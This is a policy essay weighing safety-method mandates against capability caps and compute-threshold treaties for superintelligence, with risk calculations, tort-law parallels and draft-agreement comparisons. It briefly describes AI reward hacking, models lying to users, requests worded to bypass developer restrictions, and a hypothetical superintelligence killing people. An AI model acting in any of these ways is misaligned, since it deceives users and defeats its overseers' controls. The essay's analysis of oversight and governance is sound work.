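# Capping AI capabilities or mandating safety methods: what follows for policy if no known alignment method is enough

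## Alignment methods and the kinds of rule a government can make

Governments can try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by regulating how developers build AI systems, for instance by requiring particular tests or audits, or by limiting how capable the systems become and how quickly. Which approach makes sense depends partly on whether developers already have methods that would keep an AI system under control even when it far outstrips human ability. If they do, a law requiring everyone to use those methods could remove most of the danger, but if they don't, a law requiring the methods that exist would leave most of it in place.

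The question matters most for superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many AI companies openly say they want to build it. The question is urgent partly because of automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because of this automation.

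### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is essentially a set of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, which together determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights in two stages.

In pretraining, software feeds the model an enormous body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and adds that developers mostly harness the resulting intelligence rather than design it from scratch.

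The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

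Developers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring used to train a model, but they do not write down its goals, and they find out what they have made largely by watching what it does. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal. Scores alone do not show which goal a model has learned, either. A model that has learned to do what its user asks and one that has learned to produce whatever its grader rewards will earn the same marks as long as the grader is right. They behave differently when the grader has a flaw, such as a software test that a program can pass without working. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such a flaw.

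### What alignment methods do

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, or to check that it does. Training on feedback, the method that shapes the model directly, is the reinforcement learning just described, with a grader that scores conduct as well as skill. Some developers also write the principles they want the model to follow. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a set of values and principles. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered, Amodei described the model as reading the constitution and keeping it in mind during every training task.

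Evaluators test a model after training or between rounds of it. They give the model dangerous requests, tempting shortcuts or simulated jobs and record what it does. Some play the attacker and try to provoke bad behavior, which is called red-teaming. A test gives evidence about the situations that someone thought to include. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) objects that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has yet imagined.

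Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in a model's weights and internal signals correspond to which ideas or plans, so that they can catch a bad aim before it shows in the model's behavior. Scher and colleagues write that researchers can sometimes find such a pattern and switch it on, though most of the model's inner workings remain opaque.

In monitoring, people or other AI systems watch what a model does while it is in use and step in when something looks wrong. Many models reason in written steps before they answer, and developers can read those steps or automate the reading with a "chain-of-thought monitor". Anthropic also monitors AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, inside the company. One of the three measurements in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concerns how well staff can oversee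 and intervene in what agents do on the company's systems.

### The disputed premise

Some researchers think these methods would not be enough for superintelligence, even if every developer used all of them well. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values". They include regulators and standards bodies in that, and they think developers are not on track to find out how before somebody builds superintelligence.

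Others deny this. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it is possible to build AI safely and that the right choices can make the risks very small, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But Amodei does not claim that today's methods are good enough, and the September essay calls for a slowdown so that developers have time to improve them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether adequate methods will arrive in time, and under what conditions.

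The adoption gap is the risk that would disappear if every developer used the best known methods. The knowledge gap is the risk that would remain even then, because no adequate method exists. Similarly, distributing medicines more widely helps patients who lack access to an effective drug, but not those whose disease has no effective drug. People who accept the premise think the knowledge gap is by far the larger for superintelligence.

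### Kinds of rule

A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell the public or the government something about its systems, much as a food maker must list ingredients on the packet. It doesn't restrict what the developer can build. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) divides this category into "disclosure", where the information goes to the public, and "registration", where it goes to a regulator.

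A method rule goes further and legally requires companies to use particular safety practices, document them or be audited on them. A law that requires a certain brake design in every new car is a method rule. For AI, the law might require red-teaming before release, or a monitor on every agent, with an auditor to confirm compliance. Such a rule can only require what engineers know how to do. Guha and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by two US senators that referred to watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI output) when it might not yet have been feasible for text.

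A capability cap is a legal limit on how capable an AI system may be. It works like a speed governor, which limits a truck's speed however good its brakes are. Lawmakers could set a cap directly, for example as a maximum score on a set of tests, or through a stand-in that is easier to measure. A prohibition on superintelligence is also a capability cap, set somewhere below the level its supporters fear.

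Under conditional permission, a developer may take the next step only if it produces specified evidence of safety. In drug approval, for example, the company runs the trials and may not sell the drug until the regulator accepts the results. An AI developer could present its evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Licensing, as Guha and colleagues use the term, is a form of conditional permission. So is Amodei's June 2026 proposal, covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. As recently as January, Amodei had argued for starting with transparency laws, which impose disclosure duties.

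Pacing means deliberately controlling when systems above a given capability level are developed, without stopping development for good. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it in much the same way and allows for either a national or an international version. A pacing rule can be quite modest. For example, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

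Real proposals often mix these kinds of rule. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested "common limits" for the industry, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. (A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, and lower is better.) In the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Another limit would then apply. Each limit is a cap, the milestone makes it conditional, and the series amounts to pacing. Pachocki framed this as an industry standard, but a government could write the same structure into law.

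### Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers most often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for its capability. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), while hardware speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Both units appear in regulatory proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention figures of 10^20 FLOPS for a computing cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach that total in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

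Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is one of the few things about a model that they can measure before the model exists. Test results arrive only after training, when a dangerous capability may already be present. Compute is also hard to hide, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and it roughly tracks capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it a key determinant of what a model can do, and cite an estimate that the computing power behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. They acknowledge that it remains an indirect proxy for risk.

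A fixed compute threshold also covers less of what it was meant to cover as algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in software and data, lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. The pace of this change is already a practical concern. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. A LessWrong user called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*).

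A compute threshold can either trigger duties or prohibit training. A developer that crosses the first kind must report, test or submit to closer scrutiny, but may then continue. The thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and in a former US executive order work this way. No developer may cross the second kind. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains both. It would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP alone, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and prohibit anything larger. The upper threshold is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute.

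Mistakes do more harm with a forbidding threshold than with a triggering one. A triggering threshold set too low means some needless paperwork for developers of harmless models, while a forbidding threshold set too low deprives the public of those models altogether. If a forbidding threshold is too high, a dangerous model may get through with nobody obliged to examine it. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they choose a low figure for that reason. Developers may try to evade either kind of threshold. They could, for instance, train several models that each stay under the line and combine their outputs, as Guha and colleagues warned in 2023.

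### The debate since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei has since written that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

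Then, in October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. Their statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

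Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12, the same day as Nolan's report (2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). By the end of that month, President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlined legislation including limits on how fast AI could improve itself, and again rejected a pause.

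## How the argument gets from insufficient methods to limits on capability

People who think no known method would control superintelligence often conclude that governments should limit how capable AI systems become, and put less effort into making every developer follow best practice. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The risk of catastrophe rises as AI systems become more capable.
2. At the level of superintelligence, much of that risk would remain even if every developer used the best known alignment methods.
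3. A rule can require only what somebody knows how to do.
4. A method rule can therefore close the adoption gap at most. It leaves the knowledge gap as it was.
5. A capability cap keeps developers away from the systems for which the knowledge gap is large, whether or not anyone has found an adequate method.

Risk rises with capability partly because people can recover from a weak system's misbehavior. Today's models sometimes lie to users or exploit flaws in their tests, and developers notice and retrain them. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

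A law of any kind can require only what somebody knows how to do. A legislature in 1900 could have ordered surgeons to wash their hands, but an order to prescribe penicillin would have achieved nothing, because nobody discovered it until 1928. Scher and colleagues note that governments have no alignment methods that developers lack.

If all this is right, rules mandating safety methods are not enough for superintelligence. Whether a cap on capabilities would do better depends on the size of the two gaps and how well the cap works.

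### A worked example

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that superintelligence built under present practice would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. The risk would be 15% if every developer used the best known methods, and 1% if they had a sufficient method. The adoption gap is then 5 percentage points, which is the most that mandating known methods could remove, even with perfect enforcement. The knowledge gap is the further 14 points that a sufficient method would remove, and the last point would remain even with such a method.

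Now suppose governments hold AI below the dangerous level for ten years, and in each of those years researchers have an 8% chance of finding a sufficient method. The chance that they fail in all ten years is 0.92^10, or about 43%, so the chance that they find one is about 57%. When the cap ends, developers build superintelligence with the new method if researchers have found one, and with the best known methods otherwise. The total risk is 0.57 × 1% + 0.43 × 15%, or about 7%.

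That is less than half the risk under the mandate. Part of the reduction still comes from known methods, because the calculation assumes that everyone uses them if the search fails. If developers went back to present practice instead, the risk would be about 9%.

A cap can also fail, for example because some government secretly builds a forbidden system. We pessimistically assume that any such failure means catastrophe. If the chance of failure is *f* per year, the cap holds for all ten years with probability (1 − *f*)^10, and the total risk becomes 1 − 0.93 × (1 − *f*)^10. This exceeds the mandate's 15% once *f* is above about 0.9%, so a cap with a 99% chance of holding each year would be slightly worse than the mandate.

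Other inputs give quite different answers:

| Assumptions | Risk under a mandate | Risk under a cap that holds, then a mandate | Yearly chance of failure that cancels the cap's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 15% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Known methods do almost nothing (19% risk with them) | 19% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| Known methods are good (4% risk with them) | 4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Research is slow (1% chance of success a year) | 15% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
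| A failed cap brings back the 20% risk instead of certain catastrophe | 15% | 7.1% | 9% |

The mandate is clearly better if known methods are already good, since there is then little left to gain from a cap and one breach can undo it. The mandate is also better if research is close to hopeless, because ten years of waiting then change little. A cap looks best when known methods are poor, better ones are achievable and the cap is very reliable.

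The most important assumption is what happens when a cap fails. If failure puts the world back where it started, the cap beats the mandate until its chance of failing reaches about 9% a year, ten times the break-even point in the basic case. The actual outcome may fall between that and the basic case, since whoever breaks a cap is probably less careful than the developers who obey it. If a system built in breach of the cap carried a 50% risk, the break-even point would be about 2% a year. Two people can therefore agree completely about alignment and still disagree about policy because they expect different consequences from a broken cap.

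### Care and activity in accident law

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has a version of the same problem. Economists who study accidents distinguish between how carefully people do something (the level of care) and how much of it they do (the activity level). *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of drivers and pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay for an accident only if they were careless, so careful drivers consider only their own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive. But careful drivers still hit some pedestrians, and every extra mile adds to the expected number. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, which gives them a reason both to drive carefully and to drive less.

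In Shavell's notation, *x* is the level of care, *y* is the activity level and *l*(*x*) is the expected loss per unit of activity, so the total expected loss is *y* × *l*(*x*). A negligence rule raises *x* to the proper level of care, *x**, but drivers keep driving until another mile brings them no enjoyment. Society would do better if they stopped sooner, when the enjoyment from another mile had fallen to *l*(*x**).

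A method rule regulates *x*, and a capability cap limits *y*. If care could remove all the danger, *l*(*x**) would be zero and there would be no reason to limit the activity. For superintelligence, the knowledge gap makes *l*(*x**) large. The parallel isn't exact, since Shavell assumes that more activity repeats the same activity, so losses rise in proportion. A more capable AI system does not simply repeat what a weaker one does, and its developers may learn little from experience with the weaker one about how *l*(*x**) has changed.

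American courts recognize that reasonable care cannot remove every danger. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, lists factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and so subject to strict liability. The factors, reprinted in Sykes's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (2007), include a high degree of risk, the likelihood of great harm and "inability to eliminate the risk by the exercise of reasonable care". Many courts treat this last factor as decisive, according to *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016), part of a tort-law handbook. In a 2005 case over emissions from a company's plant, the judge found no evidence in the record that the company could not have reduced the emissions or managed them safely with due care.

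Courts can also demand more care than an industry usually takes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 ruling that a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. But the owner could have bought a receiver, so the case concerned a failure to adopt an existing safeguard.

Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that frontier AI, like dynamite and pet tigers, is dangerous even in careful hands. Weil expects a court in a negligence case to ask whether the developer did the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations. The court would probably not ask whether it was reasonable to build such a poorly understood system, just as courts do not ask whether a driver's trip was worth the danger to other people.

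Weil accepts nearly all of the reasoning that leads others to propose a cap. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that known best practices are unlikely to be enough and that no set of rules could ensure safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. Yet Weil recommends strict liability rather than a cap. A developer that must pay for any harm its systems cause, however careful it was, has a reason to hold a system back when the expected damages exceed the expected profit, so the government does not have to set a capability limit. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) adds that liability works even when experts disagree about the size of the risk, whereas lawmakers need some agreement before they can pass a costly rule. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would make developers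 of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable if those systems cause a catastrophe.

Liability is poorly suited to the disasters that motivate a cap, because nobody could sue after human extinction, and damages for a large enough disaster would bankrupt a company long before they covered the harm. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses. In one example, an AI system tricks and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil concedes that with just ten near misses per catastrophe, even punitive damages would be unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

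Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Weil underrates negligence law. A Pennsylvania court has held that drug companies breach their duty of care if they knowingly market a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge wrote in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. By the same logic, a developer could be negligent simply for releasing a system it did not know how to make safe.

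If Ramakrishnan is right, a checklist of practices can require only what somebody knows how to do, but a general duty to act reasonably isn't limited in that way. Under that duty, the lack of an adequate method is itself a reason not to build. But courts would usually apply it only after someone had been hurt, which is not much use against an irreversible catastrophe. Ramakrishnan therefore also wants regulators or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

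Accident law also gives a reason to doubt that governments could set a cap well. Shavell explains that courts leave activity levels out of their standard of care because they rarely know enough to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Lawmakers who cap AI capabilities have to make the same kind of decision with less experience.

### What a cap needs besides insufficient methods

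A cap has its own requirements. Governments must be able to measure what they are limiting, the limit must remain effective, the time gained must be useful, and the benefits of delay must outweigh the harms.

Measurement is difficult because nobody knows where dangerous capabilities begin. Scher and colleagues set their limit low for this reason, but it is still hard to know whether any limit is low enough, or to show the owner of a blocked project what danger the project posed. The measurement also has to keep working for as long as the cap lasts. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, which would be a reduction by a factor of about 59,000 over the ten years of the worked example. Largely because of this trend, their draft treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as large training runs.

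Whether a cap would hold is just as uncertain. In the basic case, the choice between cap and mandate depended on whether the cap's yearly chance of failure was above or below about 1%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work against countries outside the treaty or secret projects inside it. Governments could reduce their exposure by ending the cap as soon as researchers found a sufficient method. In the example, this would raise the tolerable failure rate from 0.9% a year to about 1.3%.

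Extra time helps only if researchers can use it to find a sufficient alignment method. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have taught them little because the models were too weak. If he is right, their chance of finding a method in any given year depends on which systems they may study, and a cap low enough to be safe might prevent them from studying the most informative ones. If no sufficient method exists, a ten-year cap only postpones the danger, so governments would have to make the cap permanent. Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a long halt because they think a short one, such as five years, might reduce the risk substantially but not enough.

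The worked example also overstates the cap's benefit by assuming that researchers would have no time to search without one. Suppose superintelligence were three years away and researchers had the same 8% chance of finding a method each year. A mandate alone would then leave a risk of about 12%, and adding a ten-year cap after the three years would lower it to about 6%. The cap would therefore reduce the risk by 6 percentage points instead of 8.

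Finally, the example leaves out the harm done by delay. A ten-year cap would postpone whatever medicines, scientific results and income more capable systems would have produced, and some people would die waiting for the medicines. A supporter of the cap has to believe that cutting the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 7% justifies these losses.

### Whether method rules are useless or harmful

Closing the smaller gap can still be worth a lot. In the example, the adoption gap accounts for a quarter of all the risk, and a mandate would remove it without any new discoveries. Known methods can also prevent harm from systems well below superintelligence, which a cap would leave on the market. A cap also works better with a mandate, as the difference between 7% and 9% showed.

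A law can also require developers to search for new alignment methods, even if it cannot require them to succeed. Shavell noted that if the standard of due care leaves out research on safety technology, companies under a negligence rule will do too little of it. A legislature could address this by, for example, requiring AI developers to devote some share of their computing power to alignment research. Weil doubts that prescriptive rules can make companies look hard for new methods, and suggests prizes, subsidies and government investment as well as liability. Governments can use either approach to address the lack of adequate methods without capping capabilities.

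A more serious objection is that method rules might give false assurance. A developer that has passed its audit can tell customers, investors and judges that its system is safe, when the audit shows only that it followed the best practice available. Weil contrasts this with nuclear power, where engineers know how to make a plant safe, so compliance with strict rules is evidence that it is. Ramakrishnan writes that under a negligence rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell management that following or exceeding best practice will give some protection against ruinous damages. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage because it gives the lawyers an argument for more safeguards. But if best practice falls far short of what is needed, the same protection could make managers more willing to go ahead.

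With the invented numbers, a mandate that cuts the risk from 20% to 15% does net harm if it raises the chance that someone builds the system by more than a third. If that chance would have been 70% without the mandate, for instance, it would have to rise above 93%. That seems a large increase for reassurance alone to cause, although a smaller adoption gap would reduce the increase needed. If known methods cut the risk only from 20% to 19%, a rise from 70% to 74% would be enough.

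False assurance could also affect politics, because legislators who have passed an AI safety law may feel that they have dealt with the problem and lose interest in a cap. If the mandate removed any chance of a cap, the risk would be 15%. Without the mandate, the risk would be 20% if no cap followed, or about 7% if a reliable cap did, with known methods as the fallback. Going without the mandate therefore gives a lower expected risk only if the chance of getting a reliable cap exceeds about 39%. Someone who considers a cap unlikely with or without the mandate should still want the mandate, even on this worst-case assumption about its political effects.

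The main reply to the false-assurance argument is that mandates build the capacity that a later limit would need. To enforce a cap, a government needs inspectors who understand training runs, legal access to developers' records and reliable model tests. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for stopping AI development an "Off Switch". They want governments to build it before agreeing whether to use it. They favor an eventual halt, though they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues similarly propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and moving in stages to the full treaty.

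How much capacity a mandate builds depends on what it makes developers do. A duty to report training compute gives the government the figure that a compute-based cap would limit, and a duty to test for dangerous capabilities gives regulators practice in deciding where to draw a line. A duty to publish the principles on which a model was trained helps much less with either. A rule that prescribes one alignment technique could do harm if it kept developers spending money on the technique after researchers found it didn't work.

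Mandatory testing might also change minds about a cap. Ramakrishnan points out that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the dangers of their own systems, because a record of known risks helps the people suing them. A law that forced developers to investigate and let outsiders see the results could produce evidence that known methods were failing, or that they worked better than supporters of a cap expect.

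Lawmakers could try to prevent false assurance by ruling out a passed audit as a defense in court. Weil would go at least that far, since developers would pay for the harm they caused even if they had followed best practice. Ramakrishnan objects that this would weaken developers' incentives where the potential harm is greatest. A company worth less than $1 trillion loses everything whether its system does $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster. Under a negligence rule, extra precautions would at least improve its chance of escaping liability.

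## The case for prohibiting more capable systems until alignment is solved

A developer that faces audits or lawsuits can still choose to build a system that nobody knows how to control. Supporters of a prohibition want governments to forbid this until somebody solves alignment.

The best-known version of this view is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that superintelligence developed "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Even without hating anyone, the AI system might kill people to stop them from building rival systems, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not include human survival.

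Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's governance team, base their case on the claim that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. As evidence that alignment is far off, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. For example, in 2025 it was still fairly easy to word a request so that a frontier model produced what its developer had tried to prevent.

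People can support a prohibition for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction. It calls for a prohibition that governments could lift only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), they include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organizers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo.

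Because ending the prohibition would also require public support, solving alignment would not be enough. The statement is one sentence long and does not specify how governments would recognize superintelligence before anyone built it, or how they would stop people from building it. Supporters have drafted treaties to address these questions.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft agreement. Its central promise is that no signatory will build superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, or let anyone within its borders do so. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the rest of the agreement limits things that inspectors can count. Signatories are to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence.

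The first limit is the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be physically present and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. An expert staff called the Coalition Technical Body can examine the model during training and pause the run if something looks worrying.

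A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall published weights, but they can prevent anyone from improving those models much.

The second limit is on unmonitored hardware. Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would be affected. A cluster of that size running continuously would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Owners keep their chips and may use them to run existing models, and large data centers can stay where they are. Signatories also track new chips from the factory onward.

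The draft's third limit restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. Officials would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Applied research, such as work on medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain legal.

One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case against a publication that planned to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have decided the question, but the US government dropped it.

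An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs all this by consensus. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book, instead created an international agency whose fifteen-member council decided mostly by majority vote. Scher and colleagues gave the two leading AI powers control because the agreement cannot work without them, and because each would want to check on the other with its own intelligence services. They add that a consensus rule makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. However, the rule would also let either country block a lower threshold, making it hard to tighten the limits.

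Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign this any time soon. They sketch a possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and try out ways of verifying them.
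4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments direct resources to alignment and to problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft advise against smaller first steps that leave AI research running, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. MIRI's *Summary* of the later agreement, from May 2026, however, presents the gradual route as plausible and suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed it up.

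### Why the limits are so strict

The MIRI draft's ban on superintelligence leaves no room above today's models, because it limits training to 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to use more than ten times that amount, and about thirty models had done so by 2025. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so even those could have used up to a hundred times the limit.

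Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also think that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, and their low limit leaves a margin for algorithmic improvements made despite the ban. Because algorithms have already improved, the limit would not return AI to its 2022 capabilities. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

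Restricting research is the most unusual part of the design, and Scher and colleagues call it "normally a bad idea". They defend it mainly on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the clusters that inspectors had to find would shrink just as fast. The unmonitored allowance of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

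Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need little compute from the start. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible partly because so few people do the research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

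Proponents argue against waiting until the danger is clearer mainly because a ban has to come before the dangerous model does. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. Delay also lets chips spread more widely and gives governments time to build secret data centers. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) likewise urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". The idea now has some presence in US politics. In September 2026, members of the public used a Resistbot petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, to ask senators to co-sponsor Senator Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

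This argument against waiting creates a problem for the draft, which lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, none seemed able to speed up AI research substantially. Scher and colleagues say that a model that could automate much of that research would call for controls on running models as well as training them. A year later, Amodei attributed a drastic acceleration in AI progress mainly to models doing such research. If Amodei is right, the draft is already too permissive by its own reasoning, and an agreement signed now would have to restrict what existing models do.

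The draft also has political drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak secrets, and a government could abuse its new powers to track researchers and concentrate chips in a few places. They reply that the present course is the greater threat to liberty, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That seems a fair answer if superintelligence is near and alignment is solvable. It is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because governments would hold the monitoring powers all that time.

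### Two other designs

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a shorter treaty two years earlier: Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute offers a looser design in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which Aguirre later revised, with the legal provisions in a chapter called *How to not build AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

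| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Duties begin at | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Existing models over the limit | Legal to run | Illegal to own or use | Illegal to run |
| Research on algorithms | Restricted | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Who can change the limit | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Yearly conference of signatories, later an international agency | Governments that host AI systems |

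Miotti's treaty is stricter than MIRI's in that it forbids the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above the limit, so companies would have had to switch off GPT-4. It also bans human-level AI, however little compute went into it, and defines this as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Many of today's models arguably meet that definition.

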